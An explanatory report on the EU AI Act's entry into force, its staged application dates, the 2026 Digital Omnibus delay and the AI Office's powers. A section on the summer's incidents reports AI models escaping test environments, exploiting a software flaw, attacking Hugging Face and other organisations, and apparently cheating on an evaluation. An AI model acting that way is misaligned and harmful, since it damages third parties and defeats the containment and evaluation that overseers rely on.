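# The EU AI Act's publication and entry into force, July–August 2024

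## What was published in July 2024 and what entry into force meant

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU published it on 12 July 2024 in the Official Journal, the legal gazette in which a regulation must appear before it can take effect. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies had no new duties that day. The Act's duties were to begin in stages, the first in February 2025 and most in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

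### The law in outline

An EU regulation binds people and companies directly in every member state. National parliaments do not have to turn it into national law first, according to *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. The Act also covers importers, distributors and manufacturers who sell an AI system as part of their own product. A provider based outside the EU falls under the Act if it sells in the EU, and so does a foreign deployer if people in the EU use the system's output. Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, as are systems made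 solely for scientific research and people who use AI in their private lives. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties.

The legal scholar Smuha calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart" in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act treats AI systems as goods that their makers must make safe, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater. It distinguishes four levels of risk. Most of the examples below come from *AI Act enters into force* (2024), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on the day the Act entered into force.

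- Banned practices include social scoring. Nobody may rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting.
- High-risk systems include software for recruiting staff. Providers may sell them only if they manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. A system is high-risk either because of its use (Annex III of the Act lists the uses) or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I).
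- Chatbots carry a transparency duty: people must learn that they are dealing with a machine. Similar duties cover deepfakes and other AI-generated content.
- Spam filters, like most AI systems, pose minimal risk, and the Act adds no duties for them.

The Act's risk levels can overlap. A chatbot that screens job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to tell applicants that it is a machine. Fines for the worst breaches can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

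General-purpose AI models have separate rules, outside the four risk levels. One company may build a language model into a chatbot, which is a system, and other companies may build the same model into quite different systems. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for such models. Smuha explains that lawmakers added them because generative AI was spreading so fast, especially after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Under Article 3 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider brings the model to market, but it excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation,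 comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including testing the models, mitigating their risks and reporting serious incidents. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it.

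That definition would be hard for a regulator to apply on its own, so the law adds a numerical threshold. *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, even as the most advanced models improve and the verbal definition shifts with them.

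### From political agreement to publication

The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, had to adopt the same text. Their negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records that the Council's representative promised, in a letter of 2 February 2024, to approve Parliament's position. Parliament's vote would therefore settle the content of the law in practice.

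The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EU's legal experts had not yet validated the draft it voted on. On 16 April Parliament published a corrected version, which fixed language and numbering errors and updated references, according to DataGuidance's legal news note *EU*. Members raised no objection on 24 April, which was enough to approve the corrected version, as Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024) reported. The Council of the EU adopted the Act on 21 May, as it announced in *AI Act* (2024). The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 13 June, and it was published on 12 July.

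The text that the Council adopted contained no calendar dates for its own application. In the version before the Council, Article 113, which governs the timing, gave the general application date as an ellipsis followed by "[24 months from the date of entry into force of this Regulation]". Entry into force depended on publication in the Official Journal, so each week of delay in publication pushed back every later date by about a week.

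Forecasts from that spring were therefore too early. On the day of Parliament's vote, the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, put entry into force in May or June. On 29 May, the Euronews reporter Kroet still expected it in June (*AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*).

| | Future of Privacy Forum, March 2024 | Kroet, late May 2024 | Act as published |
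|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | May or June 2024 | June 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| Bans apply | December 2024 | November 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose model rules apply | 12 months after entry into force | May 2025 | 2 August 2025 |

Kroet's dates are slightly inconsistent. Counting six months and a year from June gives December and the following June. November and May are right only if the count starts in May, when the Council voted. Even a correct count from June would have put the bans about two months too early.

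### Publication, entry into force and application

Publication, entry into force and application are different events, though news reports in 2024 often confused them. Publication makes the official text public and starts the waiting period before entry into force. Entry into force is the day the text becomes part of EU law. Application is the day a provision begins to bind those it addresses, which can be years after entry into force.

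Under Article 113, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication. The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), which sets general rules for time limits in EU law, excludes the day of the triggering event from the count. The Act was published on 12 July, so 13 July was day one and the Act entered into force at the start of day twenty, 1 August. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, a notice from a German body for workplace safety and standards, gives the same date.

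The 1971 rules also explain why most of the application dates fall on the second of a month. A period of months ends at the close of the day with the same date as the day that started it. Six months from 1 August 2024 therefore ended at the close of 1 February 2025, and the bans applied from 2 February. The general application date, 24 months after entry into force, became 2 August 2026 in the same way. Treating 2 August, the first day counted, as the starting day would give the third of the month, but the Act states the dates explicitly, and they follow the first reading. Ordinary deadlines that end on a weekend move to the next working day, but that rule does not cover entry into force or application, so the bans could start on a Sunday.

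The Act became law on 1 August 2024, and from then on the EU could change its timetable only by passing another law, as it did in 2026. The dates filled in on publication became binding, including those for preparatory work. Member states, for example, had until 2 August 2025 to lay down their rules on penalties. The Commission also became responsible for assessing every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending.

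Entry into force also started the five-year term of the Commission's delegated powers. These let it amend specified parts of the Act without a new law, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for systemic risk. The term ends on 1 August 2029, according to the timeline at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act. The powers renew for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends.

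The AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024 did not change companies' legal position. The original application dates in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the provision, begin with 2 February 2025. A company that ran a social scoring system in August 2024 might have broken data protection law, which continued to apply, but it did not break the AI Act. In September 2024, the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) stated that some provisions were "already fully applicable". Article 113 does not support this, and the same press release put the earliest rules it listed, the bans, six months after entry into force.

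### The AI Pact

Recital 178, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying voluntarily during the transition. The European Commission had already invited companies in November 2023 to join an "AI Pact", a scheme for meeting some of the Act's requirements before the legal deadline. The invitation, *AI Pact*, promised participants help in understanding the law and a "first-mover advantage". Kroet (2024) reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* that some 550 companies showed interest at first, and about 700 had done so by the day the Act entered into force.

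Interest cost nothing, and signing did not cost much more. The Pact has two parts. One is a network with webinars and exchanges of experience, open to any organisation. The other is a set of pledges for companies that provide or deploy AI systems, which the EU AI Office (2024), the Commission's new department for AI, drafted and then revised after comments from interested parties. A company that signed agreed to make "best efforts" toward three core commitments:

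- to adopt a strategy for governing AI, meant both to foster its use in the organisation and to work toward compliance;
- to map, as far as feasible, the systems it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk;
- to promote knowledge of AI among its staff.

Signatories could add further pledges from a longer menu, such as human oversight of high-risk systems or labels on deepfakes. They also agreed to let the AI Office publish their commitments and to report on the results after twelve months. The European Commission states on its page about the Pact that the pledges create no legal obligations. They also leave out the duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office reserved for a separate code of practice. The third core commitment closely follows Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, which was due to bind providers and deployers from 2 February 2025, so the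 first signatories took on that duty little more than four months early.

The Commission announced those signatories on 25 September 2024. There were 115, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI but not Meta or the French AI company Mistral, according to Stieffatre in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. A Meta spokesperson said the company was concentrating on complying with the Act itself and might join the Pact later.

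By December 2025 the Pact had 3,265 members, and more than 230 of them had signed the pledges. The AI Office had received 105 reports, ten fewer than the number of companies on the first list. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) gives these figures and states that every signatory had started internal work on the core commitments. That is weak evidence of early compliance, because the companies reported it themselves and starting internal work is an easy standard to meet. The complaints in the reports are more informative. Companies wrote that they needed timely technical standards and official guidance, and the Commission drew on their feedback when it proposed the Digital Omnibus.

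## When each part of the law was to apply, and how the dates changed

Article 113 of the AI Act set a general application date of 2 August 2026, with several exceptions. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* reproduces the article as the Official Journal published it in July 2024. The last column of the table gives the dates now in law, after the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date set in 2024 | Provisions | Date now in law |
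|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; general provisions, including definitions and the duty of AI literacy | Unchanged, but two new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; rules on the bodies that certify high-risk systems; penalties, except the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
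| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including transparency duties and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Unchanged, with four extra months for older generative systems to mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's preamble explains most of this order. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Recital 179*, the bans came first because those practices posed an unacceptable risk. The rules on general-purpose models came next because the technology was advancing and spreading so quickly. National authorities and certifying bodies had to be working before August 2026, so the provisions that create them also started a year earlier, as did those on penalties. The recital doesn't explain the extra year for AI in regulated products or the delay to the Commission's fines.

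### Duties before penalties

The Act's chapter on penalties did not apply until 2 August 2025, so for six months a banned practice was illegal but carried no fine under the Act. This was deliberate. Recital 179 acknowledges that the bans would have their full effect only once enforcement was in place, but gives two reasons for starting them early: the seriousness of the risks, and an effect on "other procedures, such as in civil law".

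Suppose a company scored people on their social behaviour in March 2025, landlords refused them flats because of unrelated conduct, and the company stopped at the end of the month. The company would have broken the AI Act, but no authority could have fined it under the Act at the time, and a later fine for what it did in March would conflict with the general principle against retroactive punishment. A rejected tenant could still sue and cite the breach, though the claim's success would depend on national law. If the company had continued into August 2025, it would have risked a fine for the later period, but only in a country that had adopted penalty rules and named an authority to apply them.

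Even then, the rules for enforcing the bans were incomplete. Chapter IX, which covers market surveillance and remedies for individuals, kept the general start date of August 2026. National authorities therefore had a legal basis for fines a year before they had the Act's full rules on investigation.

Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with their duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, compel them to comply or fine them until 2 August 2026. Article 113 delayed Article 101, which provides for the fines, until that date. The Commission's investigative powers are in Chapter IX, Section 5, which began to apply on the same day.

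### Systems and models already on the market

The bans apply to both old and new systems. Article 111 has special rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models already on the market.

Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *The AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a provider released one model in July 2025 and another in September 2025, the July model need not comply until August 2027, but the September model needed technical documentation and a public summary of its training content from its release. The Commission could not act on a breach, for example by fining the provider, until August 2026. The Omnibus did not change these dates.

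The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The 2024 text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The Omnibus tied it to the new application dates, which makes it 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

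The European Parliament and Council also clarified in the Omnibus what "already on the market" means. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without certification, as long as the design stays the same.

CV screening is an Annex III use. If a provider first sold a CV-screening tool to private employers in 2025, the tool would have been exempt in August 2026 under the 2024 dates, but a significant redesign in early 2027 would have brought it under the high-risk rules at once. Under the new dates, the provider can redesign the tool until 2 December 2027 without triggering those rules. It can then sell the latest version to new customers indefinitely, provided it makes no further significant changes. A competitor that first sells a similar tool in mid-2027 gets the same exemption, whereas under the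 2024 dates it would have had to comply from its first sale.

### How the Omnibus moved the dates

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available for Annex III uses, and twelve months after for regulated products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, records that the Council and Parliament's committees both preferred to use those two deadlines as fixed start dates. The committees approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

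Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's note *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). Two political groups had tabled fourteen other amendments, none of which passed. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the Official Journal published the Omnibus on 24 July. Lawmakers set a three-day wait instead of the AI Act's twenty, so the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. A twenty-day wait would have delayed it until 13 August, after those rules had begun to apply.

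The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of their providers and deployers. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Some generative systems got a shorter extension. From 2 August 2026, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as AI-generated. For systems already on the market by then, the final law gave providers four more months, until 2 December 2026. The Commission and the Council had wanted six months, and Parliament's committees had wanted three.

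The AI literacy duty kept its date but became weaker. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies and having the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy instead.

Parliament and the Council also added two bans that were not in the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate or manipulate:

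- realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent;
- child sexual abuse material.

The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets different bans for providers and deployers. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A company that offers a general image generator with adequate filters therefore does not break the ban merely because one user bypasses them, but it must correct misuse that comes to light. Unlike the bans of February 2025, these carried penalties from the first day.

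### Late standards and late authorities

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: technical standards were late, and so were national authorities.

A company that follows one of these harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Without standards, a company must work out for itself how to meet broad requirements, such as those on data quality or human oversight, and persuade a regulator that it has done so.

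The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to slides in the Council of the EU's document register. Kroet (2025) gives the original deadline as August 2025. A new request in spring 2025 moved it to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to apply. The same slides projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, which would have been too late for most companies even if the drafters had kept to that schedule.

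CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. If a draft gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, when national members and others comment on it, the standards bodies skip the formal vote and publish the standard. They deal with the comments in the next version, which makes early revisions more likely. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must also review each published standard before companies can rely on the presumption of conformity. Companies therefore had little prospect of a full set of usable standards by August 2026.

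Member states were also late in naming national authorities. By 2 August 2025, each state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify systems before sale. Germany was one of several states that missed the deadline, Kroet (2025) reported that month. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that the European Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points in March 2026. The list, published in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision.

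That list understates what member states had done. It omits Denmark, for example, where a law naming the authorities took effect on the day of the deadline. A country-by-country survey by the Future of Life Institute is better evidence, and it still shows a long delay. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

- nine states had named both kinds of authority;
- twelve, including France and Germany, had named one or had proposals pending;
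- six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

By contrast, all 27 member states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, a step due in November 2024. Many of these bodies, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, already existed.

The shortage of authorities affected some high-risk systems more than others. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside certifier. The provider of a CV-screening tool assesses its own product, so it could have complied without a notifying authority in its country. The lack of certifiers is therefore a better reason to postpone the rules on regulated products than those on recruitment software, though the lack of standards affected both.

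### The dispute over postponement

In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, the European Commission argued that if the dates stayed the same, the delays would raise compliance costs and slow innovation. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change which systems the Act regulated or the substance of its requirements.

Business groups broadly agreed on the need for delay but, in Niestadt's summary, differed on its form. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that lawmakers eventually chose. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to start only when standards and official guidance were available. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies could have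 to comply without the standards if these are late again. The Omnibus addresses that risk only in a recital that the Commission should have support ready in time.

The Commission estimated that its AI amendments would save about €297 million to €433 million in total. Niestadt attributes €68 million to €204 million of this to the later high-risk dates and nearly €223 million to the change to AI literacy. The postponement therefore accounts for less than half the expected savings, and the savings from it are temporary because companies will have to pay for compliance once the new dates arrive.

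The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options to compare. The second claim is hard to accept for the dates, because lawmakers had at least two options, a movable start and a fixed one, and they rejected the Commission's choice.

The main official criticism came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but were concerned about people's fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay short.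 They questioned whether a movable deadline would give companies enough legal certainty.

Lawmakers dropped the movable deadline but postponed the high-risk duties together, including those on transparency. Niestadt reports that several campaign groups, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, had opposed any delay, and that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". In the Commission's consultation, NGOs and citizens disputed the need to revise the timetable. Small companies asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, which suggests that the Commission could have met some of their requests without changing the dates.

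The EDPB and EDPS, which had opposed the exemption for existing systems since 2021, also pointed out that a later cut-off would extend it to more systems. This is the strongest objection to the Omnibus. Late standards are a good reason to give companies more time, but not to keep a CV-screening tool first sold in 2027 outside the high-risk rules once standards are available. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties but kept the cut-off at 2 August 2026, so that systems first sold after that date would have had to comply from December 2027.

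## The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), and works under that department's annual management plan. It is not an independent agency. Under the AI Act, the Commission holds the powers over general-purpose models and entrusts the work to the Office, so the Commission would decide any fine against a model provider.

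### Who supervises what

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems |
| National authorities | Bodies named by each member state | Supervise most AI systems, including most high-risk ones |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | An EU authority | Supervises AI systems that EU institutions use |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act in the same way |
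| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society and other interested groups | Advises the Board and the Commission |

A company that trains a language model answers to the AI Office for the model. If a bank builds that model into a tool for assessing loan applications, a national authority supervises the tool.

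The Board, the panel and the forum cannot fine anyone. The AI Office acts as the Board's secretariat and gives the panel and the forum administrative support. The forum started late and held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, two days before the Board's tenth, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The Decision of January 2024

The Commission created the Office before Parliament or the Council had voted on the Act, which it could do because it was reorganising its own department. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024. It refers throughout to "the forthcoming Regulation" and explains that, after the political agreement of December 2023, the Commission wanted to start preparing as soon as possible. The Office therefore had tasks at first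 but no powers over companies.

Most of those tasks concerned the Act:

- developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, especially very large ones with systemic risk;
- watching for unforeseen risks and responding to alerts from the scientific panel;
- investigating possible breaches and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions on them;
- helping to draft guidelines, detailed rules and requests for technical standards;
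- encouraging codes of practice and monitoring how companies carry them out.

The Decision also required the Office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, contribute to the EU's competitiveness, work with startups and represent the EU's approach to AI in international cooperation.

The Commission provided no new money for the Office. Its officials were to be DG CONNECT staff who already worked on AI or moved over from other work. The Digital Europe Programme, an existing fund for digital technology, was to pay for the Office's other staff and its operating costs. The operating costs came out of the programme's AI budget, so the Office's supervisory work had to compete for money with the programme's other AI activities.

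### The set-up of June 2024

The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May 2024. It took effect on 16 June, about six weeks before the Act entered into force. Kroet described the Office as a restructuring of an existing unit. Its head was Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. The Commission planned for the Office to have 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers and policy specialists, but still had to recruit about 80 of them.

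The Office had five units, whose heads appear in Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024):

- regulation and compliance, under Kilian Gross;
- AI safety, with no head yet;
- AI and robotics, under Cécile Huet;
- AI for societal good, under Martin Bailey;
- AI innovation and policy coordination, under Małgorzata Nikowska.

Two advisers, one on science and one on international affairs, completed the structure. The lead scientific adviser post was also vacant in mid-June, and an internal source told Agence Europe not to expect an announcement on either post before the summer. The Office therefore began work without the two officials best placed to lead its assessment of the most advanced models.

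### Criticism of the design

*EU AI Office* (2024), an analysis by the civil society group CAIDP Europe, welcomed the early start but regretted the "opacity" around it. The group wanted a real consultation on what each unit would do. It called the Office a "slight adaptation" of the old directorate for AI and digital industry. It also asked what part the Commission's justice department, which is responsible for fundamental rights, would play and how the Office would coordinate with the enforcers of the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets.

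The January Decision had partly answered the last question by requiring the Office to coordinate its supervision with the enforcement of those two laws. On fundamental rights, it required the Office to cooperate with other Commission departments but did not mention the justice department. The Commission's argument that the matter was urgent explains why it moved quickly, but not why it consulted so little.

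The Office later did better on consultation and rights. In November 2026 the Commission asked for public comments on a draft template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. The Office had written it with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, Uuk reports. The advisory forum also gives outside groups a formal role, and one of its two elected co-chairs comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation.

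The Office's closeness to industrial policy is harder to dismiss. The official who had run the Commission's policy for the AI industry now supervised that industry, and three of the Office's five units mainly promoted AI. An official with both jobs could be reluctant to act against a company whose investment the Commission wants. There is little sign of this in the Office's conduct in 2026. It sent formal questions to leading developers within weeks of gaining the power to do so. But questions burden a company much less than a fine or a recall, and the Office had not yet imposed either.

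Staffing remained a weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This figure does not show whether the whole Office reached 140, but 36 people is a small team for examining the most capable models of several companies. The European Parliament and Council evidently saw a problem too, because they added a provision to the Omnibus that the Office must receive adequate resources. In the preamble, they called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The provision does not change the EU's budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

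In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign and policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for the EU to be able to check what providers declare about their own models, for example on computing power and test results. The Act's most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

The Office eventually appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) mentions the appointment but doesn't give the adviser's name or the date of the appointment. It is unclear when the Office appointed the head of its safety unit.

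### Powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had a series of powers over providers of general-purpose models:

1. **Request information.** The Office can demand documents and answers from a provider. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
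2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model and demand access to it.
3. **Require measures.** The Commission can tell a provider to meet its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
4. **Restrict or recall.** It can require the provider to limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
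5. **Fine.** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent is only €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies. The Commission does not have to go through every step in order. Refusing to provide information is enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

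### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests suggested that it now expected providers to have their documents ready. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

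Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models against theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Some developers of the most advanced models received these questions. Others did not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

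Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that "dozens" of companies had received requests under the Act. The figure of more than 30 refers to the copyright requests, not to the number of companies that had to explain their safety practices.

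### The dispute over the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. They had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic said its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

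Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX had published its report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), on 9 October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

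*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), lawyers who contest the Commission's reach argue that both incidents happened in tests and are therefore exempt. But Bloomberg's unnamed sources familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

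It may matter whether the models were already on sale. A provider must keep assessing the risks of a model it has released in the EU, even while running further internal tests on it. Stan calls Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, the company's flagship. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, the exemption is a weaker defence than for an unreleased prototype.

Under the lawyers' reading, the Act would not cover how a developer contains a model before its release, even though the model can already do serious damage outside the laboratory, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This large gap is a good reason to change the exemption, but it does not prove that the current text allows a fine.

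A company could also challenge a fine for the attack on Hugging Face as retroactive, because the attack took place before the Commission could fine model providers. The Commission would find it easier to penalise a failure to assess risks if that failure continued into August.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings.

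### What the Omnibus added

The 2024 text already gave the AI Office a role in supervising some AI systems, namely those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 75 to make the Office the sole supervisor of two groups:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group develops both;
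- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or that are themselves such a service.

National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group, namely AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

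If a company trains a language model and sells a CV-screening tool based on it, the AI Office supervises the company, but a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the tool. If a startup builds a similar tool on another company's model, national authorities supervise both the startup and its customers.

When investigating these systems, the Office can do more than request documents. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. Companies can also offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of finding a breach.

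National authorities can ask the Office to look into a suspected breach, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act. It also receives reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises. Where the Act requires an outside assessment before sale, the Office is responsible for certification, although independent certifiers carry out the assessments. It may set up an EU-level sandbox, a supervised environment where companies can test new systems before release.

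The Omnibus gives the Office five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Under draft Commission rules, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Companies would be able to see the Office's evidence only through outside advisers.

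## The first steps toward the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model providers only in general terms. Article 53 requires them to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content using the AI Office's template. They must also give the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and give information about the model to companies that build it into their own systems. Free and open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose systemic risk.

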